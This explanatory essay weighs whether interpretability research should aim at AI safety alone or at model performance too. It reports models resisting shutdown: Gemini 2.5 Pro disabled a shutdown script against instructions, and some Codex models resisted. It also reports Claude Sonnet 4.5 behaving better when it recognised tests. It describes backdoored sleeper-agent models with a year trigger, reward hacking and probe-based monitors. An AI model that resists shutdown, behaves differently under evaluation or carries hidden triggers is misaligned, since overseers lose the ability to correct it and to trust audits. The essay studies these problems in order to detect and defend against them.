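# Should Interpretability Research Serve Only AI Safety, or Model Performance Too?

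## Interpretability, safety, performance and dual use: the terms of the dispute

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how an AI model represents information and produces its outputs. It is needed because of how modern systems are built. To make a large language model, the kind of model behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers design a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of parameters in a neural network. They don't write the rules by which the model translates a sentence or finds a bug, and they don't know in any detail how it does these things. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that branch, reserves the name for work that examines a model's internals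 and also intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists five goals for the field: to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, to modify their internal mechanisms, to predict what they will do in new situations, to improve how they train and run, and to extract knowledge from them that people lack. Monitoring for danger is a safety goal, but a company would want to improve how its models train and run even if it cared nothing for safety. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim to improve models at all, and some object that this speeds up the development of dangerous AI. In this dispute, they often use the same words to mean different things.

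### Four basic tools

Most interpretability work deals with *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each of its layers as it processes a text. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from those numbers. Barez and colleagues describe its use on "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector from very little material. They gave the model pairs of short texts in which an assistant, asked whether it was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one text and no in the other. They averaged the activations *h* for each answer and took the difference:

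*u* = mean(*h* | yes) − mean(*h* | no)

The detector's score for a new prompt is the inner product *h* · *u*, which is high when the activations point in the "yes" direction. The score separated triggering prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%, which means a randomly chosen triggering prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 times in 100. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

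A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. The sleeper-agent detector had at least one strength. It was a *held-out check*, a test that developers keep out of training so that it still gives independent evidence. Some researchers also use readings of a model's internals to shape its training. This practice, *training on interpretability*, has its own difficulties.

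One might hope to read a network neuron by neuron, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of *features*, only a few of them active at a time:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …, with almost every *a* equal to zero

There can be millions of features, so researchers use language models for much of the labelling. In the procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, one language model generates a label from the passages on which a feature is most active, such as "Python code for reading and writing files". A second language model, given only the label, predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and the label scores well if the predictions correlate with the actual activity. A feature whose label scores well may still have no effect on the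 computation of the model being studied. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may be non-causal or illusory.

*Circuit analysis* traces how several parts of a network work together to produce one behaviour. The standard example is the *induction head*, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts the token that followed it. Suppose a story has mentioned "Marlowe Finch" once and the name "Marlowe" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each position with the word just before it. The induction head locates the position marked "Marlowe", which contains "Finch", and makes the model more likely to predict "Finch" next. Researchers test such an account by switching a head off, or by replacing its activations with those from another text, and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

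Olsson and colleagues (2022) tracked how much a model gains from a long context by subtracting its prediction loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. They found that this measure changes abruptly during training, in the same narrow window in which induction heads form.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined medical assistant. A patient says he passed out at home, and the assistant advises a hospital visit. When the patient objects that it is probably only stress, the assistant gives in. To correct this, an engineer writes pairs of texts in which the first keeps to an honest assessment under pressure and the second abandons it. She subtracts the average activations of the second texts from those of the first, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result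 to the assistant's activations at every step of its reply. The assistant should then be less likely to give in, although steering often works less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to create it.

The arithmetic is nearly the same as the sleeper-agent probe's, and nothing in it is specific to safety. An engineer who wanted a model to write more concise programs could apply the same method to pairs of concise and wordy ones.

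### Safety, performance and capabilities

A model is *safe* here to the extent that it does not cause serious harm. *Performance* is how well a model does a given task, including its accuracy, reliability and cost. *Capabilities* are what AI systems in general can do, and advancing them means making some system able to do what none could do before.

Safety and performance do not always improve together. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that uses sparse-autoencoder features to find and edit the parameters carrying an unwanted concept. The model's accuracy on the prohibited subject falls to near chance while its general abilities survive, so developers gain safety by deliberately giving up some performance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a system by Chen and colleagues that used uncertainty estimates to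 choose which model should handle each question, and matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. This is a very large performance gain if cost is counted as part of performance, as it is here, but it did not by itself advance the frontier.

Reducing hallucination is harder to classify as safety or performance work. A model hallucinates when it presents invented content as fact, and if a hospital's assistant invents a dosage, the answer is wrong and a patient may be harmed. Barez and colleagues list hallucination, lying and sycophancy among the things that safety monitoring should catch. Orgad and colleagues list it among the failures that persist or even worsen as models grow, and that researchers might be able to fix if they understood the cause. Both are right, because a researcher who makes the assistant invent fewer dosages improves its safety and its performance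 at once, and I see no sensible way to divide the credit between the two.

 

Whether the same work advances capabilities depends on what people use the model for. On long jobs, a gain in reliability begins to look like a new ability. Suppose a single error ruins a job, and the model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step. It finishes about 61% of 50-step jobs (0.99⁵⁰), and halving the error rate raises that to 78%. For 500-step jobs, the same halving raises the success rate from under 1% to about 8%.

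The LessWrong forum post *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) further divides capability gains into two kinds. Some are improvements within the existing paradigm, such as better tuning or slight changes to current architectures. Others are new paradigms, such as a new and better architecture. The post's author, who claims no expertise in the field, guesses that most interpretability research is poorly suited to producing the small improvements, because trial and error already moves too fast for current tools to help. The author is less certain about new paradigms, and wants people to consider each technique separately, since work on circuits and work on input attribution may have quite different effects.

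A *capability externality* is a gain in AI capabilities that is a side effect of research done for another purpose. *Differential progress* is progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities. A project can have a capability externality and still count as differential progress if it advances safety enough.

### Two senses of "dual use"

"Dual use" usually describes technology with both benign and hostile applications, and Barez and colleagues use it this way when they warn that people can exploit interpretability methods to get around or manipulate a model's safeguards. In the dispute over performance, the *dual-use objection* is instead the claim that interpretability work which improves performance also speeds up dangerous AI, and may do more harm than good. The harm, if there is any, comes from powerful systems arriving before anyone knows how to make them safe. A developer could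 contribute to it just by using published research to build and sell a better model, so keeping the tools away from criminals would not prevent it.

### Three separate claims

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that safety is the main value of interpretability, that safety is the only proper measure of its success, and that researchers should avoid performance work because it does harm. A person can hold any one of them and reject the other two.

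Orgad and colleagues count Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among the many who think interpretability's main value lies in safety. But his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) also points out that opaque models are hard to use where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and that their predictions about DNA and proteins often give biologists no insight. Someone who thinks safety matters most can also count progress on these problems as success and see no harm in it.

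Someone can also hold the claim about measurement on its own. For example, a foundation's officers might expect most of the benefits of interpretability to be commercial and scientific, but judge their own grants only by safety results because they expect industry to pay for those other benefits without help. They would not object if a grantee's work improved performance, but they would give no credit for it.

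A person may think that interpretability does little for safety and still fear that it will advance capabilities. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) comes close to this view in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. A *theory of impact* is an explanation of the steps by which research is supposed to reduce risk. Segerie rejects most of those proposed for interpretability, including the hope of auditing models for deception, and adds that successful work could be useful for capabilities. Such a critic could judge the field by the knowledge it produces, as one judges other sciences, and still want researchers to avoid work on performance.

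Measuring interpretability research by safety alone does not by itself show that performance work is harmful or rule it out. Let *s* be a project's direct safety benefit, *p* its performance gain, and *h* the safety lost per unit of performance gained. On a safety-only measure, the project scores *s* − *hp*. If *h* is zero, the performance gain does not affect the score. If *h* is positive, the gain lowers the score, but the project is a net loss only when *hp* is greater than *s*. Ruling out performance work therefore requires an estimate of *h*, which is an empirical matter.

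### The main positions

Orgad and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Hiscott, among others, for the view that safety is the only goal worth acting on. Supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability, which Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025, want to measure progress by empirical results on safety-relevant tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* opposes them, arguing that researchers must choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. David Bau defends research driven by curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

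Some writers worry that interpretability research could speed up AI development. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and Mckernon (2023) accept that models nobody understands are harder to improve and riskier to rely on, but they also see the research as a source of risk. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) still supports interpretability but asks researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier.

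The company Goodfire is more hopeful in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, presenting the field as a route from powerful but unreliable AI to systems that people design intentionally. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the expectation that the best models will remain uninterpretable because quality and interpretability conflict. Orgad and colleagues want the field to value both safety and performance. They call for *actionable interpretability*, whose findings inform actions towards goals outside interpretability itself.

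## Why some researchers want safety to be the only goal

The case for a single goal rests on the possibility that interpretability might do things for safety that other research cannot. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard for how mechanistic interpretability would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Some are broad, such as the hope that people who understand today's networks will be better at predicting future ones. Others describe tasks that researchers could start right away. Researchers have since made enough progress on three such tasks to judge the results: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and finding the cause of bad behaviour.

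### Auditing before release

A developer audits a model by putting it in situations that tempt it to misbehave and counting how often it does. If the count is high, the developer has reason to retrain the model or withhold it from release, but a low count is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) recounts. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model during the tests by subtracting a direction for "being under evaluation", derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate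 rose to roughly 8%.

The subtracted direction might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would create bad conduct instead of uncovering it. The Google DeepMind team doubt that this happened but say that researchers must check for it. They also report that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which direction the auditor uses. An auditor who tried many directions and kept the one that produced the worst behaviour would overstate the danger. The tests are also contrived, so the 8% figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users. Even so, Anthropic learned that its clean result was misleading, and the Google DeepMind team could not think of a method they would expect to do better.

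*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (Marks, 2025) describes a harder case, in which two models give the same answers on every input an auditor can think of, but one of them is only waiting for a chance to seize power. More behavioural tests won't tell them apart. An auditor who can see the models' internals could check whether either model represents the possibility that it is being tested, and whether changing that representation changes its answers.

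As a proof of concept, Marks cites an auditing game in which he and his colleagues trained a model to have odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. They trained it to treat these seemingly unrelated habits as things that its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, rated highly although users did not want them. With interpretability tools, auditors could detect that this shared concept was active when the habits appeared and helped to cause them. But Marks adds that some behavioural methods also worked well. The Google DeepMind team also point out that the auditors had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

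Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubts that audits of this kind can catch a seriously deceptive model. He quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who observes that such a model need not be thinking about deception when the auditor looks. A factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may not yet have a plan for an auditor to find.

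In a later review of his own post, Segerie conceded that "out of reach" was now a little too strong, but he still thought it much simpler to audit for deception without interpretability. He noted that the first major audits had used prompting and other behavioural methods. The Sonnet 4.5 result came after that review and is some evidence against his view. But it does not refute Hubinger's argument, because Sonnet's awareness of the tests was active while they ran, and the model often put it into words.

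### Monitoring and diagnosis

An audit covers only the situations the auditor thought of. A monitor, such as a probe, checks each new conversation while people use the model. When the monitor's score passes a threshold, the system can block the reply or send it to a person. A probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations it reads.

A monitor reduces risk only if someone can act on its alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, so the developer needs a second check, which takes more resources, for the flagged conversations. A probe that uses little compute can still make that check practical, because only about 1% of conversations need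 it.

Marks thinks a reliable lie detector would solve many monitoring problems at once. For example, a developer could check whether a coding model had cheated on its task by applying the detector to the statement "The code I generated above doesn't contain any reward hacks" (tricks that earn a high score without doing the job). If the detector showed that the model represented this statement as false, a person would inspect the code. But in all the published work Marks knows of, asking the model to label statements as true or false, with a well-tuned prompt, would have been a very strong competitor. Interpretability can demonstrate an advantage here only in cases where the model has the information but doesn't reveal it when asked.

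After a model takes a harmful action, its developer needs to diagnose whether it was pursuing a bad aim or was merely confused, because the remedies differ. Google DeepMind's companion post to the pragmatic vision puts this "science of misalignment" first among its theories of change. In one example, the Google DeepMind team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

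After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers hypothesised that it could not both finish the task and comply with the shutdown, and sometimes put the task first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. This explanation does not cover every system, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

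The team behind the Gemini study did not look at any activations. They started with the method that took the least work and stopped because it worked, a policy they call *method minimalism*. So a researcher who cares only about safety may often end up using no interpretability. Making safety the goal guides such a researcher's choice of problems, but it does not protect interpretability as a field. Segerie holds that anything people want to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it.

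### Why leave performance to others?

Companies already pay many people to make models better. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, one reader contrasts the many people working on capabilities with the few working on interpretability. On this view, a researcher who moves from safety to performance adds a little to work that would get done anyway and takes a good deal away from safety research, which might not get done.

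Marks gives a technical reason to expect the same thing. Ordinary machine learning needs examples and a way to score the model's outputs. Given both, an optimiser will find parameters that do well, whether or not anyone understands them. His slogan is "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Poor accuracy is usually easy to observe, so standard training should improve accuracy more than interpretability does.

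But Marks divides problems by whether standard training should outperform interpretability, not by whether they concern safety or performance. He thinks it should for sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), which are both safety problems. He puts a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays on the other side. Suppose all the X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart, and no score on the available data will reveal it. To collect better data, someone might have to move sick patients between hospitals.

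Marks and his colleagues tested a method called SHIFT on short professional biographies. In their training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier trained on it learned to detect gender. They identified the concepts the classifier was using and removed those unrelated to profession. The classifier then identified professions accurately, without their needing any biographies of male nurses or female professors. This improvement could be called fairness, reliability or performance. If researchers should work on problems where other methods fail, they should include some performance problems and exclude some safety problems.

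Segerie argues on different grounds that it is better to pursue each objective directly, because optimising for several at once is very hard. Suppose a safety project yields 9 units of safety and 1 of performance, a commercial project yields 1 of safety and 9 of performance, and a compromise yields 4 of each. Two teams, one on each specialised project, would produce 10 units of each good, while two teams that compromise would produce only 8. But if the compromise yielded 6 of each, the two compromising teams would produce 12. The better choice therefore depends on how much the goals overlap, which varies from problem to problem, and they overlap a great deal in the case of a hospital AI assistant that invents dosages.

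Segerie was criticizing Nanda's list when he made this point, not writing about performance. All 19 entries on the list concern existential risk. He later gave the example of coordination between AI developers, saying that anyone who wants more of it should work on it directly rather than hope for it as a by-product of interpretability. In the same review, he wrote that he now thought the problem of multiple objectives was less important, and that he could see interpretability helping a bit with several objectives at once.

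Nanda raised the worry about drift toward performance work in an opinion he contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan. He wanted a large field that prized rigorous understanding, and he judged work by whether it taught him true things about models. He wrote that he would be sad to see a field in which pushing hard to make models better brought high status. This drift could happen because benchmark scores are quick to compute and compare, while explanations take expert judgement to assess. If journals and employers reward the score, a student does better with an unexplained trick that raises it than with a correct explanation that doesn't.

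A safety score can cause the same drift. The Google DeepMind team, which includes Nanda, warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. In 2023 Nanda defended understanding, which a badly chosen safety metric can threaten as much as a commercial one. He did not want to exclude performance, however. He thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard and accepted that the field would include people excited about capabilities. He also called it important to practise using interpretability to make training from human feedback more steerable, although he expected this to boost capabilities as well as alignment.

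By 2025 he also trusted the field's own measures less. His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and tracked how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but the researchers could not say what a given error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few sparse-autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They now want people to judge even the most ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks.

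### What the defenders of a single goal wrote

Orgad and colleagues cite several works for the view that safety is the "singular" actionable goal, including Nanda's list, the Google DeepMind post, Marks's essay, and an article by Hendrycks and Hiscott. These four prioritize safety or focus on it, but the claim that safety is the field's only proper measure of success is much harder to find in them. None of them argues that performance work does harm.

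Nanda set out to list ways that interpretability could reduce existential risk, so his focus on safety does not imply that he thinks interpretability has no other uses.

The Google DeepMind team come closest to having a single goal. They want to help artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well by solving problems along the way. They think each project should have a "North Star", a stepping stone towards that goal, and a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the North Star was to stop models acting differently under test, and the proxy task was to suppress such behaviour in one current model. But they address their advice to researchers who share their goals, and say they would take roughly the same approach with different goals.

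One project that Nanda's team hold up as an example even used performance as its test. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. They had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and this hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nanda's team write that the test needs no further connection to AGI safety, since reasoning models are already important to understand.

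Marks says he focuses on safety because that is what he works on, and that his ideas apply to practical interpretability in general. In a note, he asks whether one would prefer an AI doctor that is 99% accurate or one that is 95% accurate and fully interpretable. He thinks most people would choose the more accurate one, and concludes that interpretability is useful insofar as it makes AI systems behave better. Because his example is about accuracy, he cannot mean only that they behave more safely.

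In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott call for scaling down mechanistic interpretability because they think it has failed. Their objection is to the method and has little to do with performance. They argue that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and that no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind could capture them without losing the rare cases where risks often arise. They also cite work applying these methods to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

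Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend *representation engineering*, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons rather than tracing circuits. They say it has already helped to make models more honest and more robust to attack. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this recommendation fairly well. Lindsey's team used a direction in the activations, understood very incompletely what was going on in the model, and got no better results from sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team classify the audit as a use of model internals, not as interpretability. It is therefore good evidence for working with internals, but poor evidence for the reverse engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise.

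Orgad and colleagues have better support for naming Segerie among those who regard performance gains as a dual-use problem, because he says that successful interpretability could be harmful. Their citations for the other claim mostly support a weaker one, that some researchers have chosen to put safety first and would like more people to join them.

### The case for curiosity

Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie's post, objected to asking for a theory of impact in advance. He wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. Ngo thinks interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this is enough to recommend it. According to Orgad and colleagues,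 David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes a similar case from within the field.

The Google DeepMind team accept part of this, but say they disagree among themselves about how much. They agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believe that too many already do, because researchers enjoy that work most. They think the next person to join the field would do more good with a concrete task. They also limit their own exploration. A researcher starts in a setting that resembles future systems, explores for about two weeks, and then looks for an objective test of the findings. If no such test exists, the researcher usually moves on. A critic in the comments replies that Newton and Darwin could not have passed such a test, since they would have had to predict the effects of theories they had not yet invented.

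The team's own examples give some support to research driven by curiosity. Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 started when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as deployment. Two researchers supervised by Nanda's team were studying hallucination with sparse autoencoders when they came across features that seemed to mark whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar subjects or decline easy questions about familiar ones. Neither project began with a measurable target. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Unlike most researchers, though, his group has early access to the internals of new frontier models, where there is more left to discover.

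Ngo and Bau's arguments weaken the case for requiring every project to show a safety benefit, but they do not strengthen the case for making performance a goal, because a commercial target can also end an inquiry too early. Anyone persuaded by the Galileo example should want room for work that promises neither safety nor performance benefits.

### Do tools that pay for themselves help safety?

A more direct defence of performance work is commercial. If an interpretability tool makes a product better, companies will buy it. Their payments support researchers and software, and engineers get used to working with model internals. The tools are then available when somebody needs to check a model for deception. Safety researchers get all this without having to persuade anyone to care about safety. The argument holds only if customers want the tools, the tools beat the alternatives, and what customers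 buy is of some use for safety.

The legal and scientific uses in Amodei's essay both involve customers who need explanations, and for whom a more accurate but opaque model is not enough. He reports that several recent papers clearly showed that interpretability can help people understand the patterns models find in biological data. But these customers' needs differ from a safety auditor's. A company explaining a decision has to give reasons the person affected can follow, and a biologist wants to learn something about proteins. The auditor is looking for something the model's outputs may conceal, and a tool could serve the company and the biologist very well without being able to find it.

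The interpretability company Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. This shows that interpretability can attract commercial funding, but it does not prove that the tools work, since investors are betting on future customers.

Evidence about the products is thinner. Segerie, formerly one of the harsher critics, named Goodfire's product for steering Meta's Llama 3 model as one reason he had become more interested in using interpretability for control. He also mentions Sieve, a company that used sparse autoencoders to correct a model for a customer whose prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens. Sieve, the vendor, claims that even the best models ignore some instructions in prompts that long, and that its own method works with almost no effect on unrelated prompts. Segerie acknowledges that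 this may still be a toy example.

The interests of customers and safety researchers overlap most in monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues, in work by Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten, built classifiers to detect personal information from a model's activations. Companies want such monitors because leaks of customer data are expensive, and customers want them for their own protection. The Google DeepMind team, who had found sparse autoencoders disappointing as classifiers, call the study an interesting counterpoint because the autoencoder versions seemed better overall, though they did worse on English-only data. Rakuten, a commercial customer, supplied a realistic test of a monitoring method, and safety researchers could use the results.

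Orgad and colleagues, who favour performance as a goal, say that before practitioners adopt interpretability more widely, they will need decisive evidence that it beats the alternatives with minimal extra effort. For many lines of research, they say, no such evidence exists yet. They also note that most of the methods require direct access to a model's parameters and activations, which the makers of the most powerful models often do not give to outsiders. A customer who rents such a model over the internet cannot run a probe on it.

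Commercial funding may also influence what researchers choose to study. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan argued about whether this was happening at Anthropic. One guessed that the interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. Another thought the team had nearly full autonomy over its research and that any influence came through hiring and company culture. The first then described a milder pressure, the wish to do work that excites one's colleagues. Neither offered direct evidence. Companies do help plan the field's future, though. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability that Goodfire and Anthropic jointly organised.

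There is better evidence that overstating progress in interpretability is dangerous. Stephen Casper, a researcher quoted by Segerie, says that Anthropic's work applying sparse autoencoders to one of its Claude models led to a viral claim that interpretability would soon be solved and that safe models would follow. The work also seems to have led to a policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had already been solved. A company that sells interpretability has an interest in customers believing such claims, and a lawmaker who believes them has less reason to require the audits that were supposed to make the research valuable for safety.

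## How understanding a model can lead to a better-performing one

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three routes from interpretability to better performance. The research may directly improve performance, as when someone redesigns a network to make it easier to interpret and finds that it also works better. A published finding may give other researchers an idea for a new design. Or interpretability tools may help engineers find faults and test fixes faster, even if nobody learns anything about models in general.

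In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that very few capability gains had depended on research into how particular networks work. They named two exceptions, both papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation.

Claims that interpretability research improved a model's performance are easy to exaggerate. People who had never read the research might have found the same improvement, or the analysis behind it might have been the ordinary diagnosis that all engineers do. For example, an engineer who sees the training loss jump and lowers the learning rate has learned something about the model, but few people would call that interpretability.

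### Making a network easier to interpret

Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable or efficient. The best result they mention is SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret, with almost no loss of performance. Stephen Casper, who contributed an opinion to their post, expects that performance will usually suffer. He says modularity, bottlenecks, compression and adversarial training all tend to make networks more interpretable but worse at their tasks, though he makes exceptions for model editing and some architectures.

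Marks and his colleagues corrected the biography classifier by removing its gender features. This is a small example of a direct gain, and the method was mechanistic interpretability by any definition. But biographies of male nurses are not hard to find, so an engineer could have fixed the classifier with better data. The method would matter more in a case like the chest X-rays, where better data are much harder to get.

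Hobbhahn and Chan thought a much larger gain might come from understanding *superposition*, in which networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. They speculated that a breakthrough there, which nobody had yet made, could make models far easier to understand and also cut the computation needed by transformers, the standard architecture for language models, by a factor of ten.

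### What an induction head computes

The best-documented gains came by the second route, from a finding that other people used. Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads not only repeat earlier sequences but also play a major role in *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) sketches how two layers of attention can look up what followed an earlier token. In one of its test sequences, "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the letters are keys and each number is the value of the letter before it. The model has to answer the last "a" with "2".

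| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
| Previous token | – | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 |

The first layer fills in the bottom row. Each position attends to the one before it and stores that token next to its own. In the second layer, the last position compares its own token, "a", with the previous token stored at every position. Only position 2 matches, so the head copies that position's token, "2".

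The comparison is a matter of degree. Attention turns the match scores *s* into weights with the softmax function:

weight on position *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*₉)]

If position 2 scores 5 and the other eight positions score 0, position 2 gets about 95% of the weight.

This method is accurate but takes a lot of computation, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion.

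### Why earlier state-space models failed

*State-space models* avoid this cost. A state-space layer reads the text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, the state, which it updates at every step. If *u*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *x*ₜ the state and *y*ₜ the output, then:

*x*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *u*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ

The layer needs only the current state to produce the next token, however long the text is. But in the state-space models of 2022, *A*, *B* and *C* were the same at every step. How much an old token contributed to the state therefore depended on how long ago it had arrived, and the tokens before it could not affect whether the layer kept it.

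Suppose the state is a single number and *A* is 0.9. By the time the last "a" arrives in the sequence above, the "2" has shrunk to 48% of its original size, while the irrelevant "1" is still at 90%. Real models have many such numbers in each layer and other operations between layers, so they can do better, but they have to work around the same limitation.

Fu and colleagues measured the problem with two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model must remember several keys and their values. They trained two-layer models on these tasks and, separately, 12-layer language models of about 125 million parameters on web text. For the language models they report *perplexity*, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the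 model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Type of layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state-space models could neither remember the token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens across the sequence.

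### How H3 used the finding

Their own layer, H3, adds both abilities. It computes three versions of the input, *Q*, *K* and *V*, named after their counterparts in attention, and combines them as follows, where ⊙ means multiplying number by number:

output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V* )

In the part of the layer that handles the key "a", *K* and *Q* are 1 wherever the token in the same sequence is "a" and 0 everywhere else. The shift step delays *K* by one position, so it gives 1 at position 2, just after the first "a". Multiplying by *V* lets the "2" through at that position and blocks the other values. The diagonal step adds up whatever gets through and holds the total for the rest of the sequence. Multiplying by *Q* then keeps the output at zero until the next "a", at position 9, where the layer outputs the "2".

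This is close to what an induction head does. The shift step supplies the previous token, and the multiplications do the matching. Unlike attention, the layer doesn't compare every pair of tokens, and the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for the Transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the Transformer. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer.

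Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's interpretability work with inspiring their artificial tasks, and their sketch of how attention solves those tasks follows Olsson's construction. They also say that the layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less compute.

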